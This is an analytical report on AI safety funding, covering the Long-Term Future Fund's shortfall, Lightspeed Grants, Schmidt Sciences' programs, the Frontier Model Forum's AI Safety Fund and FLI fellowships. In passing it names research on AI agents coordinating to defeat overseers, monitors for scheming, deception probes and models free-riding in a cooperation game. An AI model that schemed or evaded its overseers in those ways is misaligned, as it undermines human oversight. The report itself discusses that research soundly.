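The $7.5 million budget corresponds to the threshold of 2.0 and the $5 million budget to 2.5. The only agent foundations project among the 20 would therefore have received money under the 2022 bar but not after the bar rose. However, its applicant had spent an earlier grant studying machine learning safety without substantial results, so the low rank may reflect the applicant more than the field.

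The other examples don't suggest that the fund cut risky work first. Independent research with very uncertain results appears at the two smallest budgets, while the master's degree and the conference trip, both fairly safe uses of money, come last. The ranking is rough, because managers scored carefully only when an application was close to the threshold.

In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten more fictional examples, this time based on the most promising applications it had recently turned down for lack of money. Two were largely theoretical. One was $100,000 for a doctoral student working partly on the mathematics of learning from rewards, and the other was $130,000 for independent research on topics such as whether an AI's values stay stable when it reflects on them. Together they made up almost half of the $467,000 total for all ten. They were also the longest, at 16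 and 12 months, while the other stipends with a stated length ran for four to nine months.

That is some evidence that theory was common just below the funding bar, but the fund didn't choose these examples at random, and the rest were varied, including experiments on a chess-playing language model, research on Australia's resilience to a nuclear war, and an immigration lawyer for someone hoping to work in the US government. The fund saw no sharp drop in quality around its bar, so very small differences in score probably decided many cases.

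A fund can also save money by paying people less. If an applicant accepts 20% less for the same work, the grant's value per dollar rises by 25%, which may be enough to meet the fund's bar for funding. The fund made such offers fairly regularly, but many applicants had better-paid alternatives. Oliver Habryka wondered whether the fund should cut stipends generally and accept losing some talented people, so that it could cope better with sudden falls in funding.

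### Lightspeed Grants as a second measurement

Lightspeed Grants, largely funded by Jaan Tallinn, opened in the middle of the shortage. It planned to give $5 million in its first round, accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million, and received about 600. In a discussion of *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a Lightspeed evaluator estimated that these requests totaled about $150 million at applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximums.

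Most of that was unlikely to get money from any funder. The evaluator had found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard they had previously used for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and guessed that they would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million, nearly double its original budget. That was 48% to 64% of what the evaluator had found, or about a third to a half if the additional grants they guessed at are included.

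These figures support the Long-Term Future Fund's claim that good projects were going unfunded, but they depend on one person's standard for a good project. They also can't be added to the fund's own gap, because the two programs used compatible application forms and many people probably applied to both.

Lightspeed's grant list is the best evidence that theoretical work could still get funded during a shortage. The narrow theory group counted earlier received $1.17 million, including $269,000 for a project that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists as "Hebbar Cognition Theory". This was 12% of Lightspeed's money, a larger share than the same kind of work received in any of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds from 2022 to 2026. Lightspeed didn't publish its rejections by subject, so it may have turned down many good theory proposals too. But evaluators who valued theory clearly kept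 funding it even when they had to reject about half of the proposals they thought worthwhile.

### What applicants went through

One person applied to the Long-Term Future Fund at the end of April 2023, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund apologized, said it had missed the emails and sent an explanation. Another person had spoken to an applicant who didn't know that the fund was putting grants on hold.

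In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) called the fund's slow replies "obviously very bad". The shortage was partly to blame, because the fund was holding applications that fell between its old and new funding bars while it looked for other funders to take them, and Zhang was putting fundraising ahead of replies. But *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* attributes earlier delays to the growth in applications, so more money alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

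Many of the people affected had no obvious alternative source of funding. Habryka reported that participants in SERI MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, were applying in large numbers to continue work they had just begun. He considered the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to fund these grants instead. One of its grantmakers said in Zhang's question session that it had no open application process for technical AI safety research and only one person working full time on grants in that area. The grantmaker also estimated that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's stronger applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy.

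It is harder to say who left the field. One researcher who commented on Parikh's announcement was leaning toward earning money to donate and doing safety research for only a few hours a week, but may not have done so. The person who ran AI Safety Support, an organization that helped newcomers to the field, said dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close it. They gave no details, and the trouble may have begun before the shortage. Some theorists with stalled applications probably took ordinary jobs, but nobody can tell from these accounts how many, or whether they would have stayed if they had heard back sooner.

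### A partial recovery

By mid-September 2023 donors had given the fund $1.1 million, which the match raised to $3.3 million. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half the target. The fund also received $564,000 of Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $198,000 through Lightspeed. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September, and donors had filled the match by December 21.

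The fund paid out $5.36 million in the eleven months to March 2024, or $488,000 a month, compared with $760,000 a month from January 2022 to April 2023. Zhang and colleagues reported that the bar had fallen back to about its early 2023 level. That bar would still have excluded the fictional agent foundations project, which needed the lower bar of 2022. The remaining strictness was partly deliberate, as the fund had raised its standards for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. Other funders and employers now supported that work, and the stricter standards left more room for less popular research.

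In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund was still arguing that it should exist at a reasonable scale, which it said would take well over $1 million a year, since $1 million paid for only about ten people. It planned to fund fewer people at the start of their careers and more who already had some training, while remaining open to "weirder" projects that other funders avoided. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which the fund published around the same time, describes more grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected.

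The fund's totals suggest that its giving never fully recovered. Its lifetime total, minus its giving in 2020 and from January 2022 to March 2024, is $16.2 million. If the fund gave all of that in the 29 months between March 2024 and its closure, it averaged about $560,000 a month. The true average must be lower, because the $16.2 million also includes grants from its other early years. These totals don't show how 2025 compared with 2024.

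Funding in the wider field fell less. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that grants for long-term and existential risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, but thought the 2025 data were too incomplete to interpret. The Long-Term Future Fund also never became fully independent of Open Philanthropy. Two years after the separation began, Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) records $602,000 for the running costs of EA Funds, the fund's parent organization.

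## Schmidt Sciences and the length of academic research

A university researcher with a grant from Schmidt Sciences can plan for up to three years, but has to settle most of the plan before starting. By comparison, a theorist on a six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund had about four months to show progress before reapplying. Schmidt Sciences publishes a call for proposals with a list of research questions, outside experts help it choose among the proposals, and the winning professors hire students and postdocs to do the work. This process favors questions that a professor can break into well-defined experiments. A new student's results may come more than three years after the call opens.

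### How the 2026 call worked

The 2026 call for the Science of Trustworthy AI program opened on February 18, according to Granted AI's listing *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, and closed on May 17. Both funding tiers, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to $5 million or more, had a three-year limit, so a larger grant pays for more people and computing power but not a longer project. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier and preferred collaborations among several laboratories.

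Staff and outside reviewers judged each proposal on its rigor, potential impact, feasibility, team, cost and fit with the agenda. Schmidt Sciences calls this process holistic and gives no voting rule. Applicants therefore can't tell whether one enthusiastic reviewer could get a proposal funded when the others disliked it, as a recommender can at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The foundation also told applicants why proposals often fail. Some promise only to "explore" a topic without naming experiments, analyses or baselines. Others don't explain what success would achieve or what could be learned from failure. These standards are sensible for experimental work but hard to meet for a theorist who is still looking for the right definition of agency. A theorist could meet them more easily by promising to prove or refute a particular statement, but that approach suits theory that is already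 fairly mature.

Only organizations with US charitable status or an equivalent can receive the money, so a theorist working alone needs a host organization. Overhead can't exceed 10%, which leaves at least $900,000 of a $1 million award for research. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, $900,000 pays for three students for three years.

Schmidt Sciences does not guarantee all three years of funding at the start. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it pays for multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, and each gift after the first depends on progress toward the goals in the proposal. This is still more secure than a six-month stipend, because the foundation expects to keep funding a project that goes well.

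### Current models and superhuman systems in the agenda

The agenda has three aims. The first is to understand why models learn goals that fail when conditions change, and to predict such failures. The second is to develop tests and training methods that still work in new conditions. The third is to oversee systems more capable than their supervisors and to manage the risks of many AI systems interacting.

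Most of the questions under these aims concern models that exist now:

| Part of the agenda | Questions | Systems concerned | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What misalignment is and how it arises (Aim 1) | 8 | Current models | Do long conversations with users make a model more manipulative? |
| How risks grow with scale (Aim 1) | 4 | Current models and their successors | Which signs during training predict later failures? |
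| Tests and interventions (Aim 2) | 12 | Current models | How likely are failures too rare to appear in a test? |
| Oversight across a gap in ability (Aim 3) | 8 | Systems beyond human ability | What can a weak overseer reliably verify about a stronger model? |

The rest of Aim 3, on interacting systems, mostly concerns the kinds of agents that companies are already deploying. One of its questions is how to detect agents that coordinate to defeat their overseers.

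A quarter of the 32 questions in the table are about superhuman systems. Researchers would study even these with experiments on current models, for example by having a weak model play the human's role and supervise a stronger one. Schmidt Sciences wants oversight methods for deployed systems to keep working however wide the gap in ability between overseer and system becomes. An experiment with two current models can show that a method fails, but a success is much weaker evidence that the method would work across a far wider gap.

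Some of the agenda is close to the theoretical work described in earlier sections. Schmidt Sciences wants to know when "goal" is the right concept for predicting what an AI system will do, which resembles Alex Altair's question of whether a machine learning system contains an agent. It also wants to know which problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, a standard subject in theoretical computer science. A theorist could apply under either heading, but would need to explain plausibly how the work reduces risks from the most advanced AI systems.

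### What the program has funded

The program made its first awards in February 2025, giving $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes the aim as "concrete, implementable technical methods for testing and evaluating" language models. The recipients included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Many projects dealt with the safety of AI agents or the quality of tests, including test questions leaking into training data.

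Two months later the foundation opened a second call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025). Inference-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, and newer models were using much more of it to reason before they replied. The 20 projects listed for this round include one led by Atlas Wang. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* says that Wang's team wants to remove sensitive knowledge from a model's reasoning as well as from its final answers.

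Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the 2026 proposals by summer. In mid-November its homepage featured several other autumn awards but none from this call. Applicants may have heard privately, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the larger tier has changed what the program funds.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the titles of all 47 projects from the first two rounds. They give a rough idea of when each project could make AI systems safer:

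| Likely payoff horizon | First round | Inference-time round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about three years | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| About three to ten years | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| More than ten years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All projects** | **27** | **20** | **47** |

Benchmarks, defenses against attacks, and ways of monitoring or correcting current models have the shortest horizons. The middle group includes a study of why an attack designed for one model also works on others, and a guardrail intended as a step toward a "Cautious Scientist AI". Several projects could fit in a different group, since it is hard to judge a project's method from its title.

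Five project titles (11%) suggest mainly mathematical work on formal verification of software, game theory for multi-agent safety, statistical safety guarantees, formal treatment of defenses against malicious instructions, and the fundamental limits of inference-time compute. None is clearly agent foundations or conceptual alignment research, so theory's share would be zero by the narrow count applied earlier to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

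The foundation also supports theory less directly, as a partner in the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project received more than 800 applications and chose 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Its advisory board includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

### From a call to a result

Suppose a professor wins a three-year grant in August 2026 and wants to hire a doctoral student for it. Doctoral programs usually admit students once a year, so the new student starts in September 2027 and has substantial results two years later. A student already in the lab could start a year earlier.

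| Step | New student | Student already in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Decision | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Student starts on the project | September 2027 | September 2026 |
| Substantial results | September 2029 | September 2028 |
| Time since the call opened | 43 months | 31 months |

If the grant starts in September 2026, the new student arrives as the first annual report falls due. Somebody else must have made enough progress by then to justify the second year's money. The grant ends in September 2029, as the main results arrive, and Schmidt Sciences doesn't guarantee extensions. A five-year doctorate would run until 2032, so the professor would have to find the student's last three years of pay elsewhere. Doctoral fellowships, which pay for a student instead of a project, leave a shorter funding gap.

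Schmidt Sciences lets projects hire postdocs from the start, and it may pay several years of funding in advance where the law requires universities to have the money before hiring. This can save projects time in the first year.

In practice, the early steps can take longer than in this example. The inference-time call appeared on April 8, 2025. Almost a year later, Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reported a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan for research on motivated reasoning in language models. The grant probably came from that round, though the lab may have announced it some time after winning it.

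How much the delay matters depends on when transformative AI arrives, and many experts now think it could arrive within a few years. The table shows the chance that the research finishes first, for different median arrival dates. The median is the date by which a funder thinks arrival is as likely as not. The calculation assumes that if transformative AI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving is the same each year.

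| Median arrival, counted from the call | New student finishes first | Existing student finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 41% |
| 5 years | 61% | 70% |
| 15 years | 85% | 89% |

By the formula in the first section, waiting a year for a new student reduces the project's expected value by 29% if the median timeline is two years, 13% if it is five years and under 5% if it is fifteen years. A funder with short timelines should therefore care a lot whether the laboratory already has someone who can start. These figures are somewhat optimistic because companies also need time to adopt a result, but most projects publish something before their final year.

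### The interpretability pilot

The separate interpretability call, for grants of $300,000 to $1 million, closed on May 26, 2026. Its scope was much narrower than the main call's and was limited to deception in language models. Schmidt Sciences also wanted tools that beat methods with no access to a model's internal workings.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect when a model is knowingly giving bad advice, and it catches 80% of cases. If another language model catches 85% just by reading the conversation, looking inside the model has added nothing useful so far. This comparison guards well against elegant work with no practical benefit, but it also makes the call a poor fit for someone who wants to spend three years learning how neural networks represent concepts before building a tool. Schmidt Sciences explicitly ruled out general work on sparse autoencoders that didn't test whether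 they helped with monitoring or steering models, but welcomed negative results showing that simpler methods consistently work better.

The call was a pilot, and the foundation may invest much more if it finds signs of progress. Starting small makes sense when nobody knows whether the research will work. But if the foundation decides whether to invest more after only a year or two, early results will influence the decision most, and slower approaches may have produced little by then.

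### AI2050 fellowships

AI2050 is another Schmidt Sciences program, launched in 2022. It asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has greatly benefited society, then to work out what made this possible. The fellowships are much shorter than that horizon. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that the 2026 cohort has 22 early-career and six senior fellows, who will share up to $16 million over three years.

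In 2024, Schmidt Sciences funded scholars for two years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Fellowships have since become longer, based on 2025 figures from New India Abroad's *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships*.

| Cohort | Fellows | Total | Length | Average per fellow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | Up to $12 million | 2 years | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 28 | Over $18 million | 3 years | $214,000 |
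| 2026 | 28 | Up to $16 million | 3 years | $190,000 |

Fellows now get more time but less money per year on average. The averages combine senior and early-career awards, so they don't show what any one fellow receives.

Not all fellows work on safety. University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* describes a project on finding new medicines, and Akari Asai of Carnegie Mellon will study how AI agents can support scientific discovery. Others work on problems close to the Trustworthy AI agenda. Andrea Bajcsy is developing ways to guide robots that behave unpredictably. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Francis Bach will build an outside auditing system to assess when the evidence supports an AI's action and when the AI should defer. Bernhard Schölkopf will work on models that learn cause and effect by experimenting.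 That project could take many years to affect safety, and might improve AI capabilities first.

Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* also lists Bajcsy and another 2026 fellow, Maksym Andriushchenko, as Trustworthy AI grantees. If the two awards pay for related work and don't overlap much in time, a young professor could pursue one line of research for five or six years. No single grant covers that much time, but a researcher with a good record and a university post can get several in succession. A theorist who moves from one stipend to the next doesn't have a university post or its salary.

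### Is slow academic research worth funding?

Academic grants can be slow and still not support long-term research. Reviewers find it easier to approve experiments that will clearly produce a result, and students need publications to get their next job. A student who could spend three years on one hard question has good reason to write three papers on easier ones instead. The resulting work may be better suited to a conference than to helping a company make its next model safe.

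In 2026, Schmidt Sciences warned applicants that proposals for new benchmarks often fail because they lack evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to or predicts how models will behave. This warning should discourage one easy kind of paper, but the academic job market will still reward students for publishing often.

Schmidt Sciences justifies funding academic research by arguing that AI companies have weak incentives to do safety work whose benefits are spread widely or far in the future. Its program goals include methods that remain useful as the technology changes. If a professor finds a way to tell whether a safety test predicts real behavior, engineers could apply it to models that don't exist yet. Slow research would then miss some early benefits but still be useful.

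The same delay can ruin a project tied to one kind of model. Much of the inference-time round concerns models that write out their reasoning in words. If companies switched to models that reason through internal numbers people can't read, a three-year study of written reasoning could be out of date before it was finished. One funded project studies this hidden reasoning. Six-month grants are usually better for questions about a particular generation of models, while three-year grants are better for questions about how tests and training generalize.

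By that standard, the agenda suits academic grants better than the first 47 projects do. Many of its questions are about what will still hold when models change, whereas about three quarters of the projects seem likely to be useful within three years or not at all. The 2026 call may change this, since its larger tier favors depth on a few core questions.

The case for training researchers depends less on which project they choose. A student who spends two years on a benchmark that nobody uses may still become good at designing tests, and can apply that skill to the models of 2030. Some of these students will join AI companies, where they could work on safety or on making models more powerful. If a funder's median AI timeline is two years, the benefit of training usually comes too late. If the median is ten or fifteen years, that benefit could easily be worth more than the papers.

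## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund funds projects for at most a year, a third of the maximum at Schmidt Sciences. It pays almost entirely for work on AI models that companies have already deployed. AI companies helped pay for the fund, and their association now manages it. The fund's short horizon may reflect the companies' interests, or just its small budget and short lifespan.

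### From the Meridian Institute to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the fund in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* connects it to the companies' pledge at the White House that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The fund's main purpose was to develop new evaluations and new methods of red teaming, which means probing a model for harmful abilities or outputs. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund's total at $12 million.

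The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund at first. It began the first round of grants in April 2024, for researchers it had invited. The second round was open to universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission, and proposals were due in January 2025. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it would close, and the Forum took over. The Forum made the second-round awards in November, about ten months after the deadline.

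Such a delay harms this kind of research more than it harms theory. In January, applicants had to propose tests of deployed models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had released a new generation of models by the time the money came. If a test designed for one generation is useful for two years, a ten-month wait uses up over 40% of that time, while the same wait would hardly affect a fifteen-year research program.

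### What applicants had to promise

The fund's strictest condition, stated in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, is that its money go only to research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. Agent foundations research couldn't qualify, because a proof about all possible agents isn't research on a deployed model.

The AI Safety Fund's second round had three requests for proposals (2024), on biosecurity, cybersecurity, and AI agents. The biosecurity call also covered specialized AI tools for biological design. Budgets ran from $350,000 to $600,000 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and up to $500,000 for agents. These amounts could comfortably support a theory group, but all three calls limited projects to one year, so the group would have had to finish something in that time.

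Evaluators judged a project's impact partly by whether people could use the results in practice. They also wanted a timeline with clear milestones, direct relevance to frontier models, and a plan for how other scientists would validate the findings. A team building a benchmark can promise to write 300 questions by March, give them to five models by June, and compare the scores with human experts' by September. As with Schmidt Sciences' call, a theorist would find these standards much harder to meet.

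The fund's focus on public safety also favors near-term work. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls mostly concern what people could do with the help of current models. They invite proposals for benchmarks and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. The cybersecurity call includes forecasts of AI's effect on attacks, but the product is a forecasting method that a team could deliver within a year. The agent call leaves more room for long-term work because it covers unexpected behavior in complex agents and ways to oversee systems as they become more autonomous, although applicants still had to study deployed models.

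Some of the topics may take much longer than a year to solve. In its biosecurity call, the AI Safety Fund invites work on removing dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that attackers can't recover it, and on safeguards that still work after users retrain a model whose weights are public. The fund acknowledges that existing removal methods are typically vulnerable to attack. No second-round grant has a title that mentions either problem, though the fund may have received few good proposals on them.

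### The grants

The fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for biosafety evaluations, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behavior in AI. The Forum's annual report names only two of the recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which both completed their projects before the second round of awards. It describes the rest of the round only by theme. All these themes concern current models, so most of the work probably had a payoff horizon of under three years.

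The second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the project titles. The table sorts them into the same bands as Schmidt Sciences' projects:

| Recipient | Subject | Likely payoff horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model | Up to about three years |
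| California Institute of Technology | Detecting proteins that mimic biological threats | Up to about three years |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity | Up to about three years |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safeguards and their attackers | Up to about three years |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Up to about three years |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work by people with and without AI | Up to about three years |
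| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems | Up to about three years |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Up to about three years |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from agents that operate computers | Up to about three years |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralized oversight of networks of agents | About three to ten years |
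| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | About three to ten years |

Nine of the 11 projects (82%) have short horizons, compared with 74% of Schmidt Sciences' first 47. The difference means little with so few projects, since moving one to the longer band would lower the share to 73%. Neither funder has a project whose horizon is clearly longer than ten years.

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received grants in both rounds, for a different project each time. A grantee that delivers can evidently be funded again, but neither case shows the fund paying for a second or third year of work on the same hard question.

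### Two tests of dangerous biological knowledge

SecureBio used its first grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well an AI model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 questions that combine text with original photographs and microscope images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material but cover practical skills that could be used in medicine or in an attack.

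The questions are hard even for specialists, who scored 21.1% on the text-only ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent AI model. The report counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need images, so the test may have more than one version. AI models outperformed human experts on these troubleshooting questions almost immediately, according to April 2025 results cited in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026).

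The test was therefore useful within about a year of the first grants. At least one AI developer has since added it to its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But the test also quickly became less useful in one respect, because once models score above the experts, "better than an expert" no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Evaluators then need harder tests, such as the agent tasks in SecureBio's second grant.

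Nemesys Insights produced the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework. It follows the steps an attacker would need to take, so developers can see where a model would help an attacker most and concentrate their safeguards there. The framework contains about 1,000 prompts, tools for running them, and advice on reducing the risks. In June 2025 the Forum was holding back the data and papers while reviewers checked whether publishing them would help attackers. A first paper on the framework's structure has since come out, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it.

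### Sanctions among AI agents

The University of Toronto's project comes closest to longer-horizon research. It concerns how agents regulate one another through sanctions, a question that will still matter when companies have replaced today's models. The Forum names the university but not the researchers. Five months before the award, a team that included a Toronto computer scientist published an experiment on the same subject, which gives a good idea of what such work involves.

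Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven AI agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the *N* members of the group, so an agent that contributes *c* tokens earns

(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / *N*.

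If all seven agents are in one group, each token an agent contributes returns about 0.23 tokens to that agent (1.6/7) and gives the group a net gain of 0.6. A selfish agent therefore keeps all its tokens and still receives a share of what the others contribute.

Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Members of the sanctioning group get another 20 tokens to spend on rewards, which give the recipient one token for each token spent, or punishments, which take away three. If everyone in this group contributes fully and nobody spends anything on sanctions, each earns 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. Punishing a freeloader uses the punisher's own tokens, so each agent would prefer that someone else do it.

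Some models cooperated well. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. Models trained to reason at length mostly cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of the time it gave five or fewer, which counted as free riding.

These numbers describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The question of which rules keep a group of capable, self-interested agents cooperating will stay relevant for longer. One year of experiments on deployed models can only begin to answer it, so reaching the longer horizon in the table depends on someone else funding the follow-up research.

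### Company interests or a small budget?

AI companies have clear uses for the work the fund pays for. In May 2025 the Forum published guidance on biosafety thresholds, the points at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. A developer applying such a threshold needs to test whether its model has reached it, and the Virology Capabilities Test can help.

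The Forum also exists partly to identify best practices and support standards. If companies pay for the tests and also shape the standards, "safe" could come to mean whatever a company can measure in the weeks before a release. Researchers in agent foundations might instead conclude that nobody can make a whole class of systems safe, which would be very valuable for the public to know but of little use to a company hoping to sell such a system.

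However, companies that wanted only reassurance would have chosen other projects, because the fund's tests can also produce bad news for them. A finding that models outperform virologists is an argument for expensive safeguards and slower releases, and a monitor that catches agents scheming could embarrass the agents' developer.

Philanthropists also fund the same kind of work outside the AI Safety Fund. *ABC-Bench*, SecureBio's set of biological tasks for AI agents, acknowledges funding from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other, unnamed organizations. AI companies have used its tasks to test their models since 2025. Schmidt Sciences' grants also have similar time horizons, but neither comparison is fully independent because Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences helped pay for the AI Safety Fund.

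The other explanation is that a small fund with no promise of more money chooses projects it can support to completion. Supporting one theory group for fifteen years at $235,000 a year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average for such groups in 2025, would cost about $3.5 million. The AI Safety Fund's entire $12 million would support only three such groups, and someone would have to manage the money until the late 2030s. All three groups could easily fail, whereas the same money has paid for 23 shorter grants.

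That is a good reason for one-year projects but doesn't explain the deployed-model rule. The Long-Term Future Fund supported theorists with much smaller grants and relied on later grants, from itself or others, to continue the work. The AI Safety Fund could have done the same for a few theorists, but its founders set it up mainly to evaluate existing models. The fund is also small because four leading AI companies and their partners chose to contribute only $12 million.

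The fund's time limit is probably due to its budget, and its subject matter reflects the founders' purpose. Company interest helped shape that purpose, but philanthropists shared it, and the published record contains no sign that a company changed an individual grant.

### Independence after the handover

In all three 2024 calls, the AI Safety Fund said it was independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them wouldn't rule out a proposal. Applicants had to follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and evaluators favored open publication unless it would be dangerous. Meridian's management kept the money somewhat separate from the companies, though the founders planned an advisory committee that included company experts as well as outsiders.

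The handover removed that distance. The Forum's 2025 annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of them lead policy or public affairs work. The Forum's page on the fund previously described it as independently administered, but the 2026 version says only that the Forum manages it directly. A notice on the fund's old website, preserved in an unofficial copy, presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage.

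The Forum's closeness to AI developers is an advantage in some ways, since people close to the developers know which tests their safety teams lack. But it also creates a conflict of interest. If a researcher proposes to show that a member company's safeguards fail, the grant would now be managed by an organization that answers to a board including an employee of that company. Even if nobody blocks the proposal, a researcher who hopes for another grant may choose a less awkward question.

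The Forum and Sentinel Bio are funding a laboratory study in which novices attempt a multi-step biological procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. Independent biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to release them. This is a sensible precaution against helping attackers, but if a result never appears, outsiders won't know whether it was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient.

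The handover can't have caused the fund's short horizon. Meridian still ran the fund when it adopted the deployed-model rule and the one-year limit, and the applicants had submitted their proposals months before the Forum took over.

### What is left

The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the fund's $12 million before running costs. But according to the director's letter in the annual report, more than $10 million has already been allocated, so the balance may be under $2 million. That would pay for four more grants at the second round's average of about $473,000. The Forum intends to use the remaining money for narrow, urgent projects.

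The Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund once invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds. By August 2026 the Forum had removed that invitation and listed only the two completed rounds.

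## Long commitments by the Future of Life Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation

The AI Safety Fund pays for at most a year of work. The Future of Life Institute has promised doctoral students five years of funding, and they can change subjects as AI changes. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with the aim of improving AI over the following ten to twenty years. It commits to a subject but can change whom it funds.

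### Five years for one student

The institute named its fellowships after Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021) offers them for research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and for technical work that could make one very unlikely. Such a catastrophe would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction.

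The doctoral fellowship is open to people about to start a doctorate on this subject and to current students who would otherwise lack funding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and pays $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada. Each fellow also gets $10,000 for travel, computing and other research costs. Excluding tuition and fees, that is $210,000 per student over five years, about as much as five average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

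Researchers with a doctorate can get $80,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute for up to three years, according to the University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. They need a mentor at the host university who commits in writing to supporting their research. Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* adds that the institute renews postdoctoral funding each year if progress is satisfactory.

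Fellows can develop mathematical formalisms for analyzing advanced AI, provided the analysis helps people predict or prevent existential catastrophes. They can also work on interpretability, security or benchmarks, so a student who moved from theorems to experiments would still be eligible.

The institute's lists of technical doctoral fellows, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral fellows in US-China AI governance show how many people it has taken on:

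| Class | Technical doctorates | Technical postdocs | US-China governance doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | None |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | None |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | None listed | None listed | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **4** | **5** |

The number of new technical fellows fell from nine in 2022 to two in 2025. The institute took applications for 2026 but lists no technical fellows for that year. It did not open applications in the fall of 2026 because it is reassessing the program's direction. It has given no date for reopening them.

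### What the early fellows did
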